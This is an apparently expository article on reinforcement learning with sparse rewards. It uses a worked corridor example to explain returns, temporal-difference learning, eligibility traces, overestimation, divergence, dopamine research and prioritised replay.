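# Filling the gaps between sparse rewards: value estimates, shaping rewards and intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning

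## Sparse rewards and why they slow learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*, such as a board game, a robot's surroundings, or a mathematics problem for a language model. In many tasks the reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. A chess program wins or loses only after dozens of moves, and a language model writing a long proof may receive one score for the finished answer.

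A *proxy signal* is anything an agent learns from at a step instead of, or in addition to, the task's own reward. Researchers have proposed many, some of which speed up learning of the real task while others teach the agent to do something else.

### States, returns and values

At each step, the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, often zero) and moves to the next state. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which usually gives each action a probability. The *task reward*, which some papers call the extrinsic reward, defines what counts as success.

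Later rewards matter as well as the next one, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from step t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward a little for every step the agent has to wait for it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the agent's problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return from the start. Two averages help in finding that policy. The *value* V(s) of a state is the average return from s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The *advantage* of the action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.

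A small example makes these concrete. Six states, S0 to S5, stand in a row. The agent starts in S0 and can move left or right, but moving left in S0 leaves it there. Reaching S5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. This is the simplest form of a reward for reaching a goal, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes as an indicator function that equals 1 if the state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise.

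The best policy is to go right every time. From S4 a single move earns the reward, so the best value of S4 is 1. From S3 the reward comes one step later and is worth 0.9, and each further step back multiplies the value by 0.9 again. An agent that knew these values would only need to move to the neighbour with the higher one, but it starts without them and with a bad policy. If it moves left or right at random, its values are lower and follow from a set of equations, one for each state. Each equation sets the state's value to the average, over the two moves, of the reward plus 0.9 times the next state's value.

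| State | Best value | Value under random moves | Advantage of "right" under random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0.6561 | 0.174 | 0.017 |
| S1 | 0.729 | 0.212 | 0.056 |
| S2 | 0.81 | 0.298 | 0.107 |
| S3 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.182 |
| S4 | 1 | 0.703 | 0.297 |

Moving right in S4 beats the random average by 0.297. The same correct move in S0 beats it by only 0.017, about a seventeenth as much, because an agent that keeps moving at random will probably lose the gain.

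A sparse reward makes it hard for the agent to find the reward, which is the problem of *exploration*, and then to work out which of its earlier actions produced it, which is the problem of *credit assignment*.

### Finding the reward

Exploration is only a minor problem in the corridor. An agent moving at random takes 2 steps on average to get from S0 to S1, then 4 to get from S1 to S2, because half the time it moves back to S0 and has to return to S1 first. Each further state takes 2 more steps than the last, so reaching S5 takes an average of 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 steps. A corridor that needs twenty moves to the right would take 420.

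Now change one rule, so that every wrong move returns the agent to S0. Write T(k) for the average number of steps until the agent has made k correct moves in a row. To get there it must first make k − 1 in a row and then move once more, and half the time that last move sends it back to the beginning:

T(k) = T(k − 1) + 1 + ½ T(k), so T(k) = 2 T(k − 1) + 2

This gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 steps for one to five correct moves, and 2,097,150 for twenty. The number of states is the same as in the 420-step corridor, but a mistake now erases all progress. *Curriculum Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay for Sequential Object Manipulation Tasks* (2020) describes the general pattern. If every action must be right and a random action is right with probability p, an episode of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, and the search takes on the order of (1/p)ⁿ episodes.

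The simplest form of learning does not shorten this search, because until the first success the agent has no evidence that any action is better than another. As *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, a uniformly random policy in a sparse task will probably get a return of zero for every state and action it visits.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a standard test of this difficulty called "deep sea". The agent starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it falls. Only an agent that goes right at every step earns the reward of 1, so random play succeeds in an episode with probability 2⁻ᴺ. More frequent feedback doesn't help here, because each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N and an agent that follows these small rewards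 learns to go left. The researchers tested three algorithms on grids from N = 10 to N = 50. DQN and A2C, both widely used, scaled poorly, while Bootstrapped DQN, a variant of DQN designed to explore efficiently, scaled well.

The exponential search can also be avoided. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons studied Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. They proved that either penalizing the agent for each action or changing the initial values of its estimates makes the search tractable. If all estimates start at zero and every action is penalized, an action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it has not, so the agent turns to the untried one. It then searches the corridor methodically instead of moving effectively at random.

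### Knowing which steps earned it

Suppose the agent in the ordinary corridor does reach S5, with the moves right, right, left, right, right, left, right, right, right. Seven of the nine moves were correct and two were mistakes, but the reward alone does not distinguish between them.

REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-learning methods, makes each action the agent took more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. In this episode the correct first move came eight steps before the reward, so its return is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. The second mistake, a move left in S3, came three steps before the reward and has a return of 0.729. The mistake gets more reinforcement than the good opening move because it happened later. Averaged over many episodes, the updates favor "right", which has a positive advantage in every state. But in S0 that advantage is only 0.017, while the returns the agent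 observes from S0 range from almost nothing to 0.656, so it takes many episodes to distinguish the advantage from noise.

Longer episodes make the noise worse. In its simplest form, the REINFORCE estimate is the episode's return multiplied by a sum with one term per action. Each term averages to zero given everything before it, so the variances of the terms add up. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) uses this zero average in its variance calculation. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), which deals with language models, compares the growth to a random walk and adds that a single final reward multiplies every term by the same, possibly very noisy, number. In long training runs, the noise can make the updates suddenly much larger, after which training collapses. Dividing the update by a fixed episode length doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

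Lowering γ reduces the noise because distant rewards count for less, but it also shortens the agent's horizon. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) gives this horizon as roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for the corridor's γ = 0.9. An agent can hardly adapt its behaviour to consequences many times further away than that.

In experiments, it is often hard to tell whether poor exploration or poor credit assignment is holding an agent back. Pignatelli and colleagues use the example of an agent that must pick up a key to open a door and reach a reward. Exploration has to produce the first success, if only by luck, and then more of them. Credit assignment then has to identify from those episodes that picking up the key mattered. If the agent's experience already contains enough successes and it still fails to improve, poor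 credit assignment is the more likely cause. They cite several studies in which standard algorithms learned little from a few isolated successes but did much better once they replayed those successes more often. They consider it an open question how many successes are enough.

The same survey distinguishes *delayed* rewards from sparse ones, which researchers often confuse. With a delayed reward, the agent's actions may affect the outcome all the time, but the agent sees the effect late, whereas with a sparse reward, most actions don't affect the outcome. The reward in the last row of the deep-sea grid is both delayed and sparse.

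Language models have renewed interest in credit assignment because they may write thousands of words or take hundreds of actions before anything checks the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose core methods. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still describes converting one final outcome into reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge, especially for decisions made long before the end.

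### Distance or delay?

Varying the two difficulties separately can show which slows learning more. Vastola and Rajan (2026) do this in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, using a task simple enough to solve with pen and paper. An agent must finish on a target in a D-dimensional space. It chooses M velocities, one per time step, which together determine where it ends up. At the end it receives a reward shaped like a bell curve around the target, minus a penalty for effort. The narrower the bell, the closer the agent must finish to receive a substantial reward. They call this *spatial* sparsity, and they use *temporal* sparsity to mean that the main reward comes only after all M choices.

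The agent learns by REINFORCE. Far from the target, the bell curve is almost flat, so the updates are tiny. Let d be the initial distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, and let 1/√β be the effective width of the target, which includes the spread of the agent's own random exploration. If d is large and the effort charge small, the learning time is proportional to

(2π/β)^(D/2) · exp(βd²/2) / d²

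The exponential term dominates the learning time, so moving the starting point from 4 to 5 target widths away makes learning more than fifty times slower. The typical squared distance also grows with the number of dimensions D, so the learning time is exponential in D as well. The number of time steps M does not appear in the formula, and simulations in one and two dimensions with 500 random seeds showed no dependence on it.

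The delay does add a second phase of learning. The agent first learns to hit the target by an indirect route, then straightens the route because detours take extra effort. This second phase can take longer than the first, but its rate does not depend on M.

Vastola and Rajan also found ways to avoid exponential growth in learning time with distance. If the agent adjusts its exploration to keep a fair chance of hitting the target, learning time grows only with the cube of the distance, though still exponentially with D. But the ideal exploration spreads the agent's attempts along the line towards the target, and an agent that has never hit the target does not know where that line is. Ordinary learning can have a similar effect without any deliberate adjustment. When the target's position varies a great deal from episode to episode and the agent sees features that predict it, learning temporarily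 widens the spread of endpoints, and the agent hits the target more often.

The comforting result about delay probably doesn't carry over very far, mostly because of the model's assumptions, several of which Vastola and Rajan acknowledge. The equations follow the *average* update, in the limit of very many episodes and a very small learning rate. That limit removes the noise described above, which is one of the main drawbacks of a late reward. Vastola and Rajan note that a value function used to reduce noise would have no role in their setting. They also scale the learning rate up with M; without that, learning would slow down in proportion to M, though not exponentially. The agent chooses all its velocities before it moves, so it cannot react on the way, and each time step has its own parameters.

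Credit assignment is also unusually easy in this task. Reaching the target depends only on the sum of the velocities, so every step should get the same adjustment and any step can make up for another. By contrast, if a task requires a key, no amount of later walking can replace picking it up. In the return-to-start corridor, distance and delay cannot be varied separately, because each extra state adds a time step and halves the share of action sequences that earn the reward.

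Theorems about other settings differ on how much harder it is to learn from a single total per episode than from a reward at every step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an exponential gap for an agent that must gather its own experience. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) studies an agent that learns from an existing collection of episodes. If the collection covers the relevant states and actions well, one can turn the totals into step-by-step rewards with a loss in statistical efficiency that is at most polynomial in the episode's length. The results are consistent because a collection with good coverage already contains the experience that the first agent has to find by exploring.

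The form of delayed feedback also affects how quickly an agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an episode of H steps into m segments and gives feedback once per segment. If the feedback is the sum of the rewards in the segment, using more segments hardly helps. If the feedback is binary, the bounds on how much reward the agent forgoes while learning contain the factor exp(H·r/(2m)), where r is the largest possible reward per step. With H = 20 and r = 1, this factor is about 22,000 for one segment and about 7 for five segments.

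### Signals for the unrewarded steps

Proxy signals differ in their source and in which of the two difficulties they ease. Value estimates are the agent's predictions of return, which temporal-difference learning propagates backwards from rewarded states so that a step can count as good before the episode ends. Redistributed rewards are late rewards that an algorithm moves to the earlier steps that seem to have led to them. Shaping rewards are extra rewards that a designer or a learned model adds to the task reward, usually for apparent progress towards the goal. Intrinsic rewards are ones the agent computes from its own experience or predictions, such as a bonus for reaching a new state or for being confident in an answer. Process rewards, used in training language models, depend on the quality of a solution's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

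## How temporal-difference learning carries value back from a reward

The return from any step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁

Averaging both sides over everything that can happen from a state s gives the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = average of [r + γ V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the average covers both the policy's choice of action and any randomness in the environment. The corridor's values under random moves came from equations of this form. For S3, which leads to S4 or S2, the value is ½ × 0.9 × 0.703 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.298 = 0.450.

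An agent that knows where each action leads can start from any guess and repeatedly replace every state's value with the right-hand side of its equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses approach the policy's true values, as Pignatelli and colleagues explain. With γ = 0.9, 22 passes remove at least nine tenths of the largest error.

Most agents don't know in advance where their actions lead. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, uses the agent's own steps instead. After each one, the agent adjusts its estimate for the state it has just left:

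V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, written δ. This simplest version of the method is called TD(0). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes TD(0) as combining sampling (learning from experience without a model of the environment) with *bootstrapping* (updating one estimate from another). *Monte Carlo* methods also sample, but they wait for the completed return before updating.

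Sutton and Barto, in *Temporal-Difference Learning* (2018), illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo and TD learning with a drive home. A driver leaves the highway expecting to need 15 more minutes, but gets stuck behind a truck and takes 23. A Monte Carlo learner discovers the 8-minute error on arriving home. A TD learner corrects its estimate earlier. Ten minutes after the exit, the driver is behind the truck and expects to need 10 more minutes, so the estimate at the exit seems to have been 5 minutes too low.

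### The next state's value as a stand-in reward

At an unrewarded step, r is zero, so the TD error reduces to γV(s′) − V(s), and the agent learns from the discounted value of the next state instead of from a reward. The error is positive if the next state is better than expected and negative if it is worse, even if the episode's only reward is still far away.

This helps with the credit problem in the earlier nine-move episode, where REINFORCE reinforced a late mistake more than a good opening move. If the agent already has the correct values for random moves, the TD error of each move in the corridor equals its advantage, because a move from a given state always has the same result. The seven moves right get positive errors, from 0.017 in S0 to 0.297 in S4, while the mistakes in S2 and S3 get −0.107 and −0.182. Methods that train a policy this way are called *actor-critic* methods, with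 the policy as the actor and the value estimate as the critic.

But the critic first has to learn those values. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α = 1, and every episode consists of five moves to the right, with an update after each move. In the first episode, the moves from S0, S1, S2 and S3 lead to states whose estimates are still zero, so no estimate changes until the last move.

| Estimate after episode | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
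|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value moves back one state per episode because the algorithm updates each state before the one that follows it. Replaying the first episode's moves in reverse order would carry value back to every state in the row in a single pass.

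A step size of 1 is also unrealistically large, since in a noisy task it would make each estimate depend entirely on the latest step. With α = 0.1, S4 gets halfway to its correct value after 7 episodes, but S0 takes 47. A Monte Carlo learner with the same step size would take 7 episodes for every state, because it would move each estimate directly towards the observed return. Slow learning over long delays was one motivation for RUDDER, which moves late rewards to earlier steps.

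TD(0) estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. If the agent keeps moving at random, its estimates settle around the random-move values, such as 0.174 for S0. *Q-learning* aims at the values of the best policy instead. The target for each of its Q(s, a) estimates assumes the best available action in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Even if the agent moves at random, Q-learning's estimate for going right in S0 approaches 0.6561, because the update uses the value of the best next action even when the agent takes a worse one. This makes Q-learning an *off-policy* method, meaning it can learn about one policy from the behaviour of another. It can therefore reuse old experience or learn from another agent's. DQN, one of the algorithms in the deep-sea test, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

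### Crediting many states at once

A simple way to speed up the backward movement is to look further ahead before bootstrapping. The *n-step return* adds up n real rewards and then uses an estimate for the rest:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ)

This target is the TD(0) target when n = 1 and the full Monte Carlo return when n reaches the end of the episode. In the corridor with n = 3 and α = 1, the first successful episode sets the values of S2, S3 and S4, and the second sets those of S0 and S1, so learning all five values takes two episodes instead of five.

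*TD(λ)* avoids choosing a single n by averaging all the n-step returns. A number λ between 0 and 1 controls how quickly the weights fall. If N steps remain in the episode, the target is

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ) [Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λ Gₜ⁽²⁾ + … + λᴺ⁻² Gₜ⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾] + λᴺ⁻¹ Gₜ

An agent can get nearly the same result without waiting for the end by keeping an *eligibility trace* e(s) for each state, a number that records how recently and how often the agent was there. At every step the agent multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the present state, and then uses the latest TD error to update every state in proportion to its trace:

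V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s), for all s

In the first straight run through the corridor, δ is zero for four moves and 1 on the last. By then the trace is 1 for S4, γλ for S3, (γλ)² for S2, and so on. With α = 1 and λ = 0.8, this single error raises the five estimates, from S4 back to S0, to 1, 0.72, 0.518, 0.373 and 0.269. With λ = 1, one episode is enough to raise them to their correct values of 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561.

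The straight run involves no randomness, so it doesn't show the drawback of setting λ to 1. Under random moves, the return from S0 averages 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.186, while the one-step target from S0, computed from correct values for its neighbours, has a standard deviation of only 0.017. A Monte Carlo learner would need more than a hundred times as many samples to estimate the value of S0 equally precisely. This advantage of bootstrapping depends on the neighbours' values being right. If their estimates are still zero, the one-step target is zero every time, so it has no variance but is wrong. Shorter targets have lower variance but more bias than longer ones.

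*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) applies the same compromise to training a policy. It estimates the advantage of an action by adding up the TD errors that follow it, with falling weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum reduces to the current TD error when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 it equals the Monte Carlo error Gₜ − V(sₜ), the observed return minus the estimate. Sutton and Barto derive this second identity by writing the Monte Carlo error as a TD error plus the discounted Monte Carlo error of the next step, and repeating until the episode ends. The identity is exact as long as the estimates don't change during the episode.

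Four moves from the nine-move episode show the effect of λ. The table again assumes a critic with correct values for random moves.

| Move | Return used by REINFORCE | GAE, λ = 0 | GAE, λ = 0.8 | GAE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move, right in S0 | 0.430 | 0.017 | 0.071 | 0.257 |
| First mistake, left in S2 | 0.531 | −0.107 | 0.026 | 0.233 |
| Second mistake, left in S3 | 0.729 | −0.182 | 0.100 | 0.279 |
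| Last move, right in S4 | 1 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

At λ = 0, the critic's estimates show that both moves were mistakes. At λ = 0.8, both look slightly good, because the agent happened to recover and they share the credit for the good moves that followed. Over many episodes this luck averages out, so a larger λ requires more episodes but doesn't change what the agent eventually learns. A small λ relies more on the critic's estimates, which is a problem when they are poor. If they are all zero, λ = 0 gives credit only to the last move.

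### Wrong estimates travel backwards too

TD learning passes on an error in one state's value as readily as a correct value. The maximum in Q-learning is one source of error. Suppose a state has two equally good actions, and the estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is too high in three cases out of four, so the maximum is 0.05 too high on average. With ten such actions, the bias is almost 0.1.

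This bias enters the target for the previous state, which adds its own. If every state in a long task has two such actions and errors of this size persist, the bias in the action values approaches 0.05 × γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 that is 0.45, and for γ = 0.99 it is 4.95, nearly fifty times the original error of 0.1. This is a bad case, since a clear difference between the actions would make the larger estimate less likely to be the one pushed upward by error.

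Overestimation can change what the agent does as well as what it predicts. In one textbook task, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, each of which gives a reward that averages −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Left is always the wrong choice, but at least one of the noisy estimates is nearly always above 0, so Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right.

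The remedy is to use different experience for choosing the best action and for judging it. *Double Q-learning* keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and at each step tosses a coin to decide which to update. The target for Q₁ is

r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a)

In the two-action example, an action may be selected because its Q₁ estimate is too high, but the error in its Q₂ estimate is independent and averages to zero. This almost eliminates the overestimation in the textbook task. However, double Q-learning can underestimate instead. When one action is better than the other, noise in Q₁ sometimes leads to the worse one being selected, so the target is below the true maximum on average.

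A more serious failure is *divergence*, in which the estimates grow without limit. For TD(0) with a table, Sutton proved in 1988 that the estimates converge on average, and Dayan proved in 1992 that they converge with probability 1, given suitable step sizes. But large tasks need *function approximation*, in which many states share the parameters of a formula or neural network. Updating the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others, including the state that supplied the target.

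Value estimates can diverge with only two states and one parameter, w. Suppose the estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second, and then the episode ends. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of w is 0. Suppose also that γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and w starts at 1. An update in the first state has the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is above the current estimate of w, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the estimate for the second state, which raises the next target. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200.

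The example needs three ingredients, and removing any one of them stops the growth:

- With separate table entries, the first estimate would approach 0.9 times the second and stay there.
- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of zero, and each update would multiply w by 0.9.
- With data from the policy's own complete episodes, the agent would also update the second state, where the target is zero. That update multiplies w by 0.6, which more than cancels the factor of 1.08.

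The agent in the example diverges because its data contain only the first transition, which can happen when it learns off-policy, from experience that another policy collected. Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. Many deep Q-learning programs compute their targets from a frozen copy of the network, which they refresh from time to time. That usually makes learning steadier, but here it would only slow the growth. Between refreshes w would settle at 1.8 times its old value, then grow by the same factor after the next refresh.

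The triad doesn't always cause divergence, and DQN learned many tasks despite having all three ingredients. But value estimates can be badly wrong even when they stay finite, and recent research has concentrated on this problem.

### Bootstrapping over long horizons

If small errors build up with every backup, TD learning should get worse as tasks get longer, even with plenty of data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using *offline* learning, where the agent learns from a fixed collection of past episodes. The simulated robot tasks included moving several cubes in sequence and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Each task had up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, for instance by giving the agents exact states instead of camera images.

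None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest cube task. Networks up to 35 times larger, with as many as 591 million parameters, did better on some tasks but did not master them. One of the four methods only imitates the recorded behaviour, so errors in value estimates can't explain all the failures. The researchers argue that a long horizon also makes the policy harder to learn, because the right action depends on a distant goal in complicated ways.

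To isolate the effect on values, they built a "combination lock", a version of the return-to-start corridor in which the correct action varies from state to state and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The data covered all states and actions evenly, so the agent did not need to explore. They compared one-step DQN with a 64-step version on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, information from the goal must pass through about 4,096 backups with one-step DQN and about 64 with the 64-step version.

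The one-step version deteriorated faster as the lock grew. Its TD errors were similar to those of the 64-step version, but its estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap widened with distance from the goal. The TD error can therefore mislead anyone monitoring training, even though it is what the algorithm tries to reduce. A small TD error only means that neighbouring estimates are nearly consistent with each other, and thousands of small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower refreshing of the frozen copy helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some extreme setting might still work, though it might be impractical.

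Replacing one-step with n-step targets in one method also substantially improved results on many of the robot tasks, with the network and training objective otherwise unchanged. The researchers' method, SHARSA, uses n-step targets and also splits the policy into one part that picks intermediate goals and another that reaches them. Its variants were the only methods to make meaningful progress on all four main tasks, though they didn't master every one. I would put more weight on the lock experiment as evidence about bootstrapping, because SHARSA changes several things at once.

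*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) bounds the error that accumulates when an agent selects h actions as one block and bootstraps only at the end. The term for accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and h = 5, this factor falls from 100 to about 20. But an agent that commits to a block can't react to anything that happens in the middle of it.

Ordinary n-step returns have a different drawback. When the data come from a worse policy, they can undervalue a good action because a bad one follows it. Suppose that the estimates in the nine-move episode already have their best values. The first time the agent goes right in S2, its next move is the mistake in S3. The three-step return from that point is 0.656, although going right in S2 is worth 0.81. Park and colleagues list this among the limits of their own method, which implicitly assumes that short stretches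 of the recorded behaviour are nearly optimal.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) tries to get the benefit of long stretches without this drawback. It keeps the one-step update and adds an inequality constraint. The best achievable return from an action can't be lower, on average, than what a recorded stretch earned plus the discounted best value of the state where it ended. In the example, 0.656 becomes a minimum instead of a target. A correct estimate of 0.81 satisfies the constraint, but an estimate that accumulated errors have lowered to 0.5 violates it. The method improved on ordinary TD learning in simulated locomotion and robot manipulation, with little extra running time. The minimum corrects underestimates, so it would not by itself remove the upward bias from taking maxima.

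### Dopamine and the backward shift

In the corridor table, the positive TD error occurs one state earlier in each episode. Neuroscientists have looked for the same shift in dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected rewards and, after training, to cues that predict them. Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses…*, found it in mice, in both cell activity and dopamine release. In the preprint, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (2020), mice learned that an odour predicts water, and the dopamine peak moved from near the reward towards the odour by about 4 milliseconds per trial. Simulated TD(λ) learning produced such a shift, but Monte Carlo learning did not. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, saw no such shift and proposed a rival account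 called ANCCR, in which an animal that receives a reward looks back to see which cue preceded it more often than chance would explain. In one of their eleven tests, mice received sugar water at random times, and the dopamine response grew with experience, although a prediction error should have shrunk slightly. They concede that a TD model with different assumptions about how animals represent time might still fit.

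Later tests have not settled the matter. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards. The response to the original odour fell much more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another odour preceded them, which contradicts ANCCR but fits a TD model that represents the time between trials. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, stimulated neurons that send signals to dopamine cells. The dopamine cells responded approximately to the change in stimulation over time, as the TD formula requires. By contrast, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice needed about 94 trials to learn a cue with a minute between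 trials, but only 9 with ten minutes between them. ANCCR predicts that learning per trial increases in proportion to the time between rewards, while standard TD models treat the learning rate as a free parameter. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, stopped rewarding a cue until mice ignored it, then gave rewards without the cue. The mice later relearned the cue slowly, as if the old memory had gone, which ANCCR also predicts. The three studies favouring TD share a senior researcher, Naoshige Uchida, and the three favouring ANCCR share another, Vijay Namboodiri, so a joint experiment with predictions agreed in advance would be especially useful.

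## Updating and practising backwards from the goal

Ordinary TD updates needed five successful episodes to fill in the corridor's values, because the agent updated each state before the one that followed it. An agent that knows a rewarded state can avoid much of this delay. It can process stored experience in reverse, so that each update uses an up-to-date value. It can also start practising next to the goal and move the starting point back as it improves. Starting near the goal makes successes common from the beginning, which reverse updates can't do because they only spread the effect of successes the agent has already had.

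### Updating in reverse order

Suppose the agent goes straight through the corridor once, then updates its estimates from the last move to the first, with α = 1. The estimate for S4 becomes 1, the estimate for S3 becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and those for S2, S1 and S0 become 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, so all five are correct after one episode.

Reverse updates also work when the agent makes mistakes. The table shows the Q-learning estimates after one reverse pass through the nine-move episode, in which the agent went left once in S2 and once in S3.

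| State | Estimate for "left" | Estimate for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | not tried | 0.656 |
| S1 | not tried | 0.729 |
| S2 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| S3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| S4 | not tried | 1 |

Every estimate for an action the agent tried is now correct for the best policy, and both mistakes have lower estimates than the alternatives. The opening move gets 0.656, although the return that followed it was only 0.430, because Q-learning assumes the agent will then take the best actions found so far. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) gives a similar example with four states and one stored episode of five moves. Five updates in reverse order are enough to find the best policy, while updating in random order takes more than 40 updates to find it almost every time.

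Most of this gain depends on the large step size. With α = 0.1, each update moves a state's value only a tenth of the way to its target, so a single reverse pass leaves S0 at 0.0000066. S0 needs 43 reverse passes in total to get halfway to its correct value, hardly fewer than the 47 it needs in forward order.

### Prioritised sweeping and prioritised replay

In most tasks many paths lead to each state, so the agent needs a rule for what to update next. Moore and Atkeson (1993), in *Prioritized Sweeping*, proposed one for agents that keep a table of states. The agent counts where each action has led, which gives it an estimated model of the environment, and it records the predecessors of every state. After each real step, it does the following:

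1. It updates the counts for the state it has just left and moves that state to the top of a queue.
2. It takes the top state off the queue, recalculates its value from the model, and notes the size of the change, Δ.
3. It gives each predecessor a priority of Δ times the estimated probability of moving from there to the changed state. A predecessor joins the queue, or moves up if it was already there with a lower priority.
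4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty or it has used up a fixed number of updates.

In the corridor, the first arrival at S5 changes the value of S4 by 1, which puts S3 in the queue. The value of S3 then changes by 0.9, which puts S2 in the queue, and so on back to S0. After an unsurprising step, the agent spends its updates on the states still in the queue.

Moore and Atkeson tested the method on mazes in an earlier conference paper, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with Dyna, which also learns a model but doesn't choose its extra updates by priority. Both methods made ten updates per real step. In a maze with 4,528 states, prioritised sweeping needed 59,000 steps before 98% of its decisions were optimal, while the best version of Dyna needed 245,000. When chance altered half the agent's moves, the gap narrowed, with prioritised sweeping needing 200,000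 steps and Dyna 310,000. In a small maze with 117 states, Dyna was faster.

Prioritised sweeping needs to know which states can lead to a given state. As *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) points out, this information is often available in small problems but not in large ones, where the agent has only a simulator or the real world. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, found a substitute that needs no model. DQN stores its latest million transitions (single steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state) and learns from random samples of them. Prioritised replay draws transition i with probability

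P(i) = pᵢ^ω / Σₖ pₖ^ω

where pᵢ is the size of the transition's last TD error plus a small constant. The exponent ω sets how strongly the errors matter, and ω = 0 gives ordinary random sampling. Always replaying the largest error would be a poor rule, since random rewards cause large errors that teach the agent nothing, and a transition with a small error at first might never come up again.

Uneven sampling also distorts averages. If an action sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, replaying the surprising outcome more often shifts the estimate towards it. Schaul and colleagues therefore give frequently sampled transitions smaller updates, using a weight proportional to (1/P(i))^b. They raise b to 1 by the end of training, and at that value the weights fully correct the distortion.

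With this change, DQN did better on 41 of 49 Atari games. However, when a state's value changes, prioritised replay doesn't update the stored errors of the moves that lead to it. Once the agent has learned that S4 is worth 1, the move from S3 to S4 becomes informative, but its stored error stays at zero until the agent happens to replay it. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) describes a successor that substantially improved on the Atari results.

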